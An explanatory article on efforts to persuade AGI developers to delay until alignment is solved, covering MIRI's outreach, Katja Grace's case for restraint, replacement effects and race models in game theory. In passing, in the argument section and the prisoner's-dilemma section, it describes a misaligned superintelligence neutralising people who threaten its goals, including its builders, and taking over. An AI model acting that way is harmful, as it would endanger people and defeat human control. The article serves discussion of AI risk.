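# Persuading AGI developers to solve the safety problem first: the case against racing, the replies, and the attempts

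## What developers are being asked to do, and why

Since about 2010, some people who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have argued that the researchers and companies building it should hold back until someone knows how to make it safe. They address the developers directly and appeal mainly to self-interest. Their argument is that a system nobody can control would harm its builders along with everyone else, so a developer who sees this should want to wait even where no law requires it.

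Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. A superintelligence is far more capable than any human at the same work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. An unsafe AGI is one that a developer builds before anyone has good reason to believe that it is aligned and that people can keep it under control. Capabilities research is work to make AI systems more capable rather than safer. Frontier developers are the companies and projects that train the most capable AI systems of their time. They are in a race when they give up some safety for speed to be first.

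### The argument

The case for waiting has four parts:

1. Someone could build AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe.
2. An unsafe AGI would harm its builder along with everyone else.
3. Being first with an unsafe AGI is therefore no victory.
4. So a developer who understands this has reason to wait until someone has solved the safety problem.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small charity in Berkeley, gave one reason to expect AGI to arrive before the means of making it safe. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he guessed that the fastest route to AGI is "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is very different from what engineers would design if they had safety in mind from the beginning. If he was right, a developer in a hurry takes the route on which safety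 is hardest to add. Muehlhauser's earlier *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), addressed to the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky, gives a reason to doubt that the developer could repair the mistake afterwards. The hardware for AGI may exist long before the software does. Whoever then finds the software can run it on many existing machines, and one autonomous AI could become ten billion as fast as its software could be copied.

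The same reply describes how a superintelligence could seek out and neutralise people it recognised as threats to its goals. That reasoning also applies to the people who built it, and the appeal to developers' self-interest depends on this.

The case for "no victory" is stronger when the harm is more likely. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that anyone who expects near-certain death from misaligned AI has no reason to race just because others are building it. A developer who sees a fair chance of survival, and who dislikes what a rival would do with AGI, may reason differently. The conclusion is therefore only that the developer has a reason to wait, which other reasons may outweigh.

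The argument so far applies to whoever is about to finish an AGI, but few researchers think of themselves that way. *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*, an essay from the spring of 2012, opens with the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's paraphrase of the typical AI researcher, who finds the danger fascinating but carries on because his own work "has no chance of producing a super intelligent AGI". The essay argues that the word "risk" encourages this attitude by suggesting a small chance of a sudden accident. It instead describes the problem as a deadline for working out how to build a superintelligence that shares human values. Any progress that brings the deadline closer without helping to meet it makes matters worse, the essay argues, even if the individual project is harmless.

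This widens the argument to nearly everyone in the field but makes it somewhat less precise. A commenter asked whether statistics, speech recognition, or self-driving cars counted as AI progress. The essay's author replied that there was no natural place to draw the line and that the same reasoning extended to computer hardware.

The deadline also turns a general worry about AI into a request to wait. Muehlhauser's reply to Karnofsky sets out the Institute's case in four steps: machines will eventually perform most tasks; they will not necessarily do things people like; there are ways to improve the odds that they do; and people should start on those now. A reader could accept every step and conclude only that the world needs more safety research. The request to wait also depends on the claim that time is scarce and that capabilities research leaves less of it.

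### Stop, move, or continue on conditions

Advocates of caution have asked developers for three different things, often without saying which.

One request is that developers give up capabilities research, either for good or until someone has solved the safety problem. In the discussion under *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*, a commenter called it absurd to think that the typical researcher would quit his field. The essay's author did not expect to halt AI progress either, and hoped "just to slow it down some". He said he had given up something himself by turning down offers to co-author academic papers on a theory of rational choice that he had worked on, and he had argued against publishing them.

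Researchers are also asked to move to safety work, or at least to a less dangerous topic. This is a smaller request, but the same commenter saw two difficulties. It is hard to predict which topics will advance capabilities. The field also rewards impressive demonstrations, so researchers who avoid the topics that produce them end up in less prestigious jobs, where they have less influence over the next generation's best students. He wanted researchers who changed their minds to have a way to act on it that used their existing skills and did not end their careers. The essay's author agreed that this was a hard problem and had no solution.

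The remaining request is that developers continue only under stated conditions. A conditional commitment is a promise to stop or slow down if a particular danger appears, or if others do the same. The developer may promise to pause, which means temporarily halting the training or release of more capable systems. Grace suggests that AI companies agree in advance on precautions for well-defined future situations, from closer vetting by outside parties to pausing whole lines of inquiry. This request applies more to companies than to individuals, since an engineer can resign but cannot make commitments on an employer's behalf.

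An objection to one of these requests often doesn't apply to the others. Grace reports people asking whether humanity is supposed never to build powerful AI and to "die when the Earth is eaten by the sun". That is a fair question to ask someone who wants a permanent stop, but it is irrelevant to a company's promise to wait for a particular test result. Similarly, the worry that companies will break their promises has no bearing on whether a researcher should change fields.

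Grace's phrase "slowing down dangerous AI" covers more than requests to developers. It includes slower progress in general (for instance, because funding falls), a shift of effort from risky work to other work, and a halt to categories of research until there is strong confidence in their safety. Some of her methods, such as public criticism and limits on the supply of computing power, do not require developers to agree.

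### The Singularity Institute's proposal

MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until January 2013. From about 2005 it had concentrated on the risks of advanced AI, which most scientists in the field then ignored. In June 2012 Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, began *How to purchase AI risk reduction*, a series of posts for potential donors, each with a concrete proposal and an estimate of its cost. In one of them, *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (lukeprog 2012), he suggested conversations with AGI researchers, introductory papers, short primers and a scholarly wiki on AI risk. The Institute was also studying scientists who had abandoned or spoken out about dangerous research, hoping to learn what had motivated them.

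Muehlhauser wanted to direct these efforts at highly competent researchers whose work was closely relevant to AGI. He named Josh Tenenbaum, who studies human thought with computational models at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind the Blue Brain project to simulate a brain. He does not say in the very short post what a researcher should do once persuaded.

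One commenter liked the plan because he thought Google was much more likely than the Institute to build powerful AI. Another thought the Institute should start with the few researchers who already sympathised and learn from them how to reach the rest. A harsher critic warned that serious experts would take its staff for cranks and then associate concern about safety with cranks.

A fourth dismissed the idea as propaganda to make competitors slow down. The charge had some basis, because the Institute hoped that a team sharing its outlook, possibly its own staff, would one day build a safe AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, said in the 2013 conversation that civilisation was not handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". Even a well-argued request to slow down is harder to trust when it comes from someone who plans to build AGI too.

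Commenters also quoted a success story that is no longer in the post. It described Moshe Looks, whom Muehlhauser called the head of Google's AGI team, as "now quite safety conscious" and a supporter of the Institute. One reader objected that Looks had told him in January that he was merely aware of the Institute. Another asked whether Looks had done anything to make his team's work less dangerous. There is some evidence that Looks took the concern seriously. In a conversation recorded by GiveWell (2011), Karnofsky's organisation, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quoted Looks as telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky. But nobody in the thread mentioned any change Looks had made to his work.

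By late 2013 the Institute had turned mainly to technical research. Muehlhauser explained that nobody else would do it, that it attracted strong mathematicians, and that academics were more receptive to it than to strategy papers. Yudkowsky added that he had never had much hope of handing safety results to an AGI project that was nearly finished, which implies that developers have to be persuaded before the design is settled. Jacob Steinhardt, an outside researcher, argued that the more technical safety work there is, the later a developer can add safety to a project, so persuasion can also come later. If safety has to be built in from the start, he said, less technical work is necessary but "much more outreach" is.

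### Grace's case for considering restraint

Ten years later Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, complained that the people around her had still not seriously examined slowing AI down. Her first guess was that someone should "probably" attempt it, though she had no strong view. She was more confident that people were rejecting the idea before thinking about it.

A double standard bothered Grace most. People concerned about AI had spent more than a decade trying to design a superintelligence that would be both all-powerful and good, and had met each difficulty with enthusiasm. Yet they treated the difficulty of coordinating researchers, companies and governments as a reason to drop the subject. Grace said only that it was far from obvious that restraint was harder than designing such a system, and that was enough to justify looking into it.

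She also argues that restraint is neither radical nor futile. Societies routinely hold back valuable technologies out of caution. She notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even though they never made an explicit agreement with one another. These examples show that commercial value does not make a technology inevitable. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because a vaccine gives no one power over rivals, while developers racing toward AGI expect the first to build it to gain a large advantage over the second.

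She also denies that coordination requires something like a world government. Almost nobody eats sand, and no treaty is needed to stop them, because people know it would be bad for them. If building AGI is bad for whoever builds it, good information could likewise do much to prevent it. This is the argument from self-interest again, and its force depends on how strongly developers believe that they would be among the victims.

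Grace was hopeful that developers could be convinced. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce "a decent slow-down", though she admitted to having little evidence. She rejected the charge that campaigning for delay betrays friendly AI researchers, because they do not want to destroy the world either and many of them already consider AI a serious danger. She allowed that they might still react badly, but she considered that a downside to weigh, not proof that the campaigning is disloyal.

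She did not refute every counterargument. For example, safety research may go better when more advanced systems exist to study, in which case it would be wiser to save the delay for later. She thought considerations like this could go either way.

### What has to go right

For persuasion to make AGI safer, the developer must be convinced, it must act on that conviction, a less careful developer must not simply take its place, and someone must use the time gained to make progress on safety. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, all four would succeed about 24 per cent of the time. That figure is only an illustration, and it treats each step as all or nothing. Grace warns against thinking this way, because even a temporary delay is worth something.

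Developers have to accept that the case for putting safety first applies to their own project, but the typical researcher Armstrong describes does not apply it to their own work. Developers also have to act on it. Grace observes that people are often "already intellectually convinced" but have not changed what they do, though she thinks it is not hard to help them organise.

Replacement can undo both. It happens when a developer withdraws and another, who would otherwise have come later, takes its place. Muehlhauser argued that even if six teams are careful enough to build only "tool" AIs, which just answer questions, a seventh can still build an "agent" AI, which acts on its own. Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, thought that if the leading companies backed off, a less cautious one would cause the catastrophe perhaps a year later.

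Grace replies that even a one-year delay would be very valuable. A year contains eight billion person-years, and only a tiny fraction of them has to go to something useful. In that time, safety research can advance, relations between governments can shift, and the public can come to support further delay. Recent proposals aim for much longer delays. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to put off superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that delay would give society "more time to solve the various problems that it represents". The group would do this by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries, so the plan does not rely on developers choosing to wait.

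## What is gained when one developer is convinced

The value of a delay depends on how long it lasts, and a single developer who stops may delay AGI very little. In 2011, some participants in a workshop called the Rationality Minicamp tried to estimate how many lives would be saved per dollar spent on persuasion. One of them published the result as *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011), and Yudkowsky and others criticized it in detail in the comments.

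### The 2011 estimate

In this deliberately simple model, if anyone creates AGI, one researcher chosen at random from the field has the key insight. Humanity survives if and only if that researcher is careful and takes safety seriously. Each researcher persuaded to do so therefore lowers the risk by the same amount.

The post's author thought that blog posts had already convinced the people who were easy to convince, and that some others would listen only to someone who had been their friend for years. In between was a large group who might change their minds if many different authors published good papers on safety in machine learning and computer science journals. The author guessed that 30 per cent of researchers belonged to this group and that 100 papers would win them over. Each paper would cost about $100,000, the full cost of a graduate student for a year. If the risk from AI is 10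 per cent, the reduction in risk per dollar is

(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (100 × $100,000) = 0.000000003,

or three in a billion. Put another way, $10 million lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 7 per cent.

About seven billion people were alive at the time, so each dollar would save 21 lives on average. The post gives "a little over two", which is ten times too low. Even the lower figure made the author suspicious. The author reckoned that persuasion would remain an extraordinarily good deal for donors unless the model had left out a penalty of at least a thousandfold. With the corrected figure, the penalty would have to be ten thousandfold.

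The model can also be used to estimate the value of convincing a single researcher. A commenter in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, an online discussion from 2012, guessed that about 10,000 people worked in AI-related fields. Under the model, convincing one person in a field of that size lowers the risk by one in 100,000, which is equivalent to saving 70,000 of seven billion lives, at a cost of about $3,300.

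These results depend on the 10 per cent figure, for which the post gives no argument. One reader preferred 0.000001 per cent, also with little argument, which puts the cost of saving a life at nearly half a million dollars. The reader would rather spend the money on wells in Africa. Another reader doubted that there were 100 papers to write, because an eleventh paper urging care would add little to the first ten. The author answered that many of the papers could cover neighbouring technical topics, such as the stability of an AI system's goals, and still convey that safety matters. Someone else pointed out that a couple of participants had drafted the model and that the Singularity Institute did not endorse it.

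### Concern is not competence

Yudkowsky thought it was an obvious mistake to assume that a researcher who worries about safety therefore knows how to build a safe AGI. That might require completely different techniques from the ones that would have produced an unsafe AGI, and the researcher who was about to succeed might not be good enough to master them. Persuasion could then, at most, make that researcher retire. Retiring is much harder than being concerned, because it means abandoning an exciting idea, whereas to be concerned "you just put on a look of grave concern". If concern were enough, Yudkowsky wrote, he would put practically all his efforts into publicity and academia instead of assembling a team to build a safe AGI.

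Carl Shulman, who had already criticised the model at the workshop, made a related point. If simple measures that any careful project could take are enough for safety, a group capable of building AGI would probably take them anyway once it saw that it was making real progress. If safety is hard, concern alone will not produce it. Persuasion makes the most difference between these cases, where precautions work but developers would not take them unprompted.

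Shulman also objected to choosing the winner at random. Commercial or military competition can force developers to trade safety for speed, which makes reckless projects more likely to finish first. The random draw therefore makes the future look safer than it is. He thought this counted against more than persuasion, because the same assumptions also exaggerate the chances of a small team that sets out to build a safe AGI by itself. Besides good intentions, such a team would need, for example, the ability to slow down or backtrack when it found a powerful but risky design, and it would benefit from a long lead over its rivals.

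The post's author accepted that the model was too optimistic, but not by orders of magnitude. The author argued that being safety-conscious should mean handing the project over to experts on safe AGI and using whatever they had learned by then, and that academics could do much of the necessary research if they thought it worthwhile. One reader who followed the exchange came to doubt the 30 per cent figure. The reader had found it plausible as the share of researchers who would come to believe that safety was very important, but thought fewer would act on that belief.

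A commenter called GuySrinivasan estimated these penalties. The possibility that other researchers might have the same insight reduced the value of persuasion about tenfold. The commenter then guessed the chance that being safety-conscious would work for the researchers won over by the 100 papers: 50 per cent for 2 per cent of them, 10 per cent for another 10 per cent, and 2 per cent or less, counted as 1 per cent, for the rest. The average is about 3 per cent, which reduces the value roughly thirtyfold again. Together, the two penalties reduce the estimate from 21 lives per dollar to 0.07, or about $14 per life.

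GuySrinivasan called some of these numbers "crazy", and the $14 figure is unreliable. But the calculation shows that shallow conviction could reduce the gain more than replacement could. It also shows that persuasion can still look cheap even if the estimate shrinks three-hundredfold, provided that the 10 per cent risk is about right.

### The next developer in line

Yudkowsky wrote that "all academic persuasion does is buy time, and not very much of that". He argued that if the researcher who would have destroyed the world is persuaded to retire, the next person in line destroys it instead, or the third if the second is persuaded too. He compared this to dealing through a deck until the ace of spades turns up, unless the people working on the ace of hearts solve their harder problem first.

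Suppose ten projects are trying to build AGI, and each succeeds at a steady rate of 5 per cent a year, independently of the others. Their combined rate is 50 per cent a year, so the average wait for the first AGI is 1 ÷ 0.5, or two years. If one project stops, the combined rate falls to 45 per cent and the average wait rises to about 2.2 years, a gain of about 2.7 months.

That average combines two very different outcomes. Nine times out of ten, the project that stopped would not have finished first, so its withdrawal changes nothing. In the remaining case, the world has to wait an average of 2.2 years for one of the other nine to finish. Averaged over all ten cases, the delay is 2.7 months.

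Each withdrawal adds more time than the one before. The average wait is four years after five projects have stopped, ten years after eight, and 20 years after nine. In the 2011 model every researcher counts equally, so convincing 30 per cent of them removes 30 per cent of the risk. In this example, stopping 30 per cent of the projects adds only about ten months. Shulman had similarly said that unless nearly all researchers are affected, the result is a modest delay until someone unconcerned succeeds. A commenter in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* argued that a useful measure would have to reach every project in the world, including future ones.

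The example could easily overstate the gain. If investors respond to the withdrawal by funding a new project of the same quality, there are ten projects again and nothing is gained. The steady rate also spreads the finishing times widely, but projects that all draw on the same published advances may finish within months of each other. Shulman noted that the first five nuclear powers got the bomb in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, which suggests gaps of several years, but he added that near-simultaneous development is common in science and technology.

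It could also be too pessimistic, because a project that stops also stops publishing ideas and training people its rivals might hire. If its absence slowed each of the other nine projects by a tenth, the gain would be 5.6 months, about twice as much.

Replacement also requires people willing to step in, so another proposal in the 2012 discussion was to persuade programmers to refuse work on unsafe AGI. Its author argued that programmers with the necessary skills were in such demand that they would still have plenty of jobs to choose from. They would need guidelines for recognising an unsafe project from the inside, since managers might tell them little, and perhaps a confidential hotline. An anonymous website could show them how many others were ready to strike. An employer could easily replace one programmer who refused, but would struggle to fill the vacancies if enough others joined.

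### Who stops matters more than how many

The example has so far treated the ten projects as equally safe. But the developers who are easiest to persuade are probably those who were already careful, and when they leave, the less careful ones remain in the race. Suppose three of the ten projects are careful, and an AGI built by any of them would have a 50 per cent chance of being safe. The other seven are careless, and an AGI built by any of them would have a 10 per cent chance. If all ten are equally fast, the chance that the first AGI is safe is (3 × 50 + 7 × 10) ÷ 10, or 22 per cent. The table shows how various changes would affect this figure, assuming that extra time does not by itself make anyone's AGI safer.

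| What changes | Average wait for the first AGI | Chance that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 years | 22% |
| One careless project stops | 2.2 years | 23% |
| One careful project stops | 2.2 years | 19% |
| All three careful projects stop | 2.9 years | 10% |
| One careless project becomes careful | 2.0 years | 26% |
| All seven careless projects stop | 6.7 years | 50% |

If all three careful projects stop, the world gets about ten extra months, but the chance of a safe first AGI falls by more than half. To make up for that loss, those months would have to add 12 percentage points to the chance of success, or about 14 points a year. Anyone who urges careful developers to stop is assuming that safety research can advance that fast, or that others will stop too.

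A careless project that becomes careful does more for safety than one that stops, because it could still finish first and would then probably do better than the project it beat. This assumes that being careful doesn't slow a project down. If careful projects worked at half speed, which is possible given Shulman's point about competition, the chance of a safe first AGI before either change would be 17 per cent instead of 22. Converting one careless project would raise it to 20 per cent and stopping one would raise it to 18, so converting would still help more, but by a smaller margin.

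Developers can also leave the race and work on safety. A commenter on the 2011 post saw this as the main benefit of convincing mainstream researchers, because universities employ far more clever people than the Singularity Institute ever would and already have ways of paying them to study what interests them. A developer who retires only postpones the ace of spades in Yudkowsky's card analogy, while one who moves to safety work also helps to find the ace of hearts.

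But the move helps only if other developers use the results. When one careful project leaves the race to do safety research, the chance of a safe first AGI falls from 22 to 19 per cent. To make up for this, leaving aside any benefit from the delay, its research must raise the nine remaining projects' chances by about three points. A capable team may manage that, but seven of the nine are careless, and a careless developer may ignore research that would slow it down. A team that moves therefore helps most if its methods take little effort to adopt, or if someone is also persuading the remaining developers.

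### A few companies with followers close behind

Companies, not lone researchers, now build the most capable AI systems. One commenter in 2011 already thought that a single person could not build a superintelligence and that advocates should approach managers and directors, since they would decide what the machine was for. Convincing a company's staff does not necessarily convince the company. The essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* lists possible reasons, but does not say which of them matter in practice. Managers can design decisions to favour certain views and promote the people who hold them. They can praise safety while giving safety teams resources only in proportion to what those teams add to profits. Staff may also sort themselves into teams by belief and then rarely talk to the teams that disagree.

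Convincing one company matters more when there are fewer of them. If four equal companies had the same combined 50 per cent rate as the ten projects, the average wait would grow by eight months if one withdrew, instead of 2.7. A withdrawal could also change how the other companies behave. In the model described in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, developers tend to spend more on safety when one of them is far ahead and less when they are evenly matched, so the rest might become less careful if a dominant developer withdrew.

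The eight-month figure depends on the assumption that nobody fills the gap. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, measured how far behind the followers are by comparing the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better, using scores from an index that combines many tests of ability. On average, open models were four months behind.

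The true lag may be longer. It rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with, not just plausibly higher. Open models also tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. And leading companies do not always release their best systems. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so there is no sign that the lag is shrinking.

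Suppose a follower takes four months to replace a company that withdraws. The withdrawal of one company out of four then adds only about one month to the average wait, not eight. If the four leading companies agreed to stop but the followers did not, the delay would be four months, a third of the year that Grace considered very valuable.

These figures assume that followers would need the measured lag to catch up if the leaders stopped, which may be wrong. Followers can learn from the leaders, for instance through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In an April 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI discussed how far this lets Chinese and open-model companies keep up. The more they depend on it, the more they would slow down once the leaders stopped. On the other hand, the staff and investors of a company that withdrew might go to its rivals and speed them up.

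If one company stops, its most likely replacement is another leading company. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the best models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other on the index, with overlapping margins of error. The average gap between open and closed models was eight points. Persuading one of the four companies to stop would have left three others at almost the same level.

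### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

A developer may conclude from all this that there is nothing wrong with continuing. *If I don't do it somebody else will*, published on the site Butterflies and Wheels, quotes Tony Blair using the same defence in July 2002, when he argued that if Britain stopped supplying arms, someone else would. The article argues that even moral theories concerned only with consequences cannot justify this defence. Philosophers who have studied it closely find it harder to dismiss.

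The best-known case comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much good or harm results, would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams objects, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do.

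George is in the position of the careful project in the table. If he refuses, someone worse will take his place, so he has a reason to stay if only results matter. Williams does not dispute this calculation, but he denies that it settles what George should do. A researcher can refuse to help build an unsafe AGI on the same grounds, without believing that the refusal will delay anything.

Utilitarians sometimes try to justify George refusing the job by pointing to remote effects, such as the example he would set. Williams is sceptical, because George is not a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds already.

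Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation 2003), also judges actions by their results but takes side effects more seriously. He too considers a scientist who is offered work on chemical weapons. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, while the other candidates may not care whether their work is useful. Refusing on principle can slightly improve the moral climate among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job and deliberately working slowly does less obvious harm, because habitual deceit at work is hard to keep out of the rest of one's life.

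Glover pays special attention to what he calls spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others will do it. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence falls and more people sell. Refusals could spread in the same way. In the example with ten projects, one withdrawal adds 2.7 months, but if it leads to another, the two together add six months. Glover admits that it is usually hard to tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

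Glover separates the claim that someone else will do it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To answer the second claim, he imagines 100 armed bandits who come upon 100 villagers eating lunch, each with 100 beans on their plate. If each bandit takes one bean from every plate, no bandit noticeably harms any villager, yet the villagers lose their entire lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. He applies this only to harms that come in degrees, and not to elections, where a vote either decides the winner or has no effect on who wins, though the reason to vote is stronger when the outcome is less certain.

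If 10,000 equally productive researchers would otherwise take two years to build AGI, and progress is proportional to their number, the departure of one delays it by about an hour and three-quarters. Nobody knows how close the result will be, so even a delay that short has some small chance of deciding whether someone solves the safety problem in time, much as a single vote can decide an election. This is a reply to researchers who say that one person's work is too small to matter, but not to those who would be replaced at once by someone equally productive.

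Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), teaching notes on the paper, summarizes Glover's view that an action that really makes no difference is not wrong, but that apparent cases of this are often misleading. Glover describes a little-known scientist who has a large family to support and almost no prospect of any other job, let alone a useful one. For him, the excuse that refusing would make no difference might hold. Glover contrasts him with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal could have an enormous effect because so many people would notice it. The excuse is therefore weakest for eminent researchers and the heads of leading companies, whom advocates of caution also most want to convince.

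## When knowing the danger stops a race, and when it does not

In the example with ten projects, each project was careful or careless from the start. Real developers choose how careful to be while watching their rivals. The head of a company may therefore accept that an unsafe AGI would kill everyone and still decide that the company has to hurry. Game theory, which studies choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, helps show when that decision makes sense. Researchers who have applied it to AGI disagree about whether a greater fear of catastrophe slows the race.

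### How competition wears away precautions

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly determines who wins, so a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

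Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and with e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, since the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 rather than 1 − e. The price is an extra chance, x/n, of winning and causing a disaster. The gain and the price balance when

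s = μ ÷ (e × n),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. Extra teams lower the safety level because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter. Enmity lowers it because losing hurts more.

Knowledge changes the calculation. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak and takes more care if it is strong. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up allows. With μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of a disaster:

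| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Companies today publish test results, and groups such as Epoch AI compare them, so the companies' situation is probably closer to the last column than the first.

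These patterns have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. If skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

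Every team in this model understands the danger exactly, and most of them still cut corners. But how careful they are depends on how bad they think a disaster would be, because enmity compares the harm of losing with the harm of a disaster. If winning is worth V, losing is worth nothing and a disaster is worth −D, then e = V ÷ (V + D). Take five teams that know one another's capabilities, again with μ = 2. If they think a disaster is no worse than losing, the risk is 67 per cent. It falls to 45 per cent if they think a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and to 12 per cent if they think it is nine times as bad. In this case, convincing the teams that a disaster would be worse than they thought does make them more careful.

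Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity directly, by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. Merging projects also reduces the number of teams. Keeping capabilities secret could help too, but secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

The teams in that model can vary their precautions but cannot decline to compete. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine whether to compete at all. They write mainly about the United States and China, though the same reasoning applies to two companies. They begin with the view they oppose, that whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control of everyone else.

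On that view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the payoffs in three steps. The table shows what one developer receives in each situation.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | Only this developer races | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
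| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning brings less power than they think | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, racing is worth 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The paper then argues that a race increases several largely independent risks. A misaligned AGI might take over, or people might use an aligned one to seize power. A country might start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI first. Repeated disruption might make societies collapse, or people might gradually hand control to AI systems because competition rewards it. A race would also leave safety researchers less time with each generation of systems, and testing for danger achieves little if competitive pressure keeps developers from stopping when they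 find it.

All this lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both developers race, but racing is still the better choice whether or not the rival races. So both may race even if they agree that the race is terrible. This would change only if joining a race were worse than letting the rival win it, which would put the payoff when both race below 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction might be that much worse than a rival's victory, but they leave the possibility aside.

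Next they question the value of winning. A small lead might not be enough to dominate anyone, and a country that falls behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage or bomb its data centres. Racing alone is then worth 3, the same as mutual restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. However, racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. A developer with these payoffs therefore gains nothing by holding back, even if it is certain that its rival will hold back too.

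Their last step makes more difference because it adds the benefits of cooperation. States that cooperate could share safety techniques, prevent misuse and check that others keep their promises, so mutual restraint becomes worth 5. The race is now a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each state does best by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or races. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race for superintelligence a trust dilemma, which is another name for the same game. They argue that the beliefs that might drive the United States to race, above all the belief that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, also imply that a race would be extremely dangerous.

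In a stag hunt, a developer should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With the payoffs in the bottom row, it needs to think the chance of that is more than one in three. This threshold depends on the exact payoffs, and the paper warns against relying on anything but their order. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the order would be the same, but the chance would have to be more than two in three.

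### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of racing alone only because winning might bring less power. But a developer who races alone may also build an unsafe AGI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from 2026 on the forum LessWrong, takes this into account. If nobody builds a superintelligence, both sides get 0. If only one side builds it, that side wins V when the system is aligned and loses D when it is not. With a probability q of catastrophe, building alone is worth (1 − q)V − qD. That is worse than holding back when

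q > V ÷ (V + D).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable only when q exceeds 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay points out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, have both put the danger at 10 per cent or more. It argues that, by their own estimates, an agreement not to build superintelligence should be feasible.

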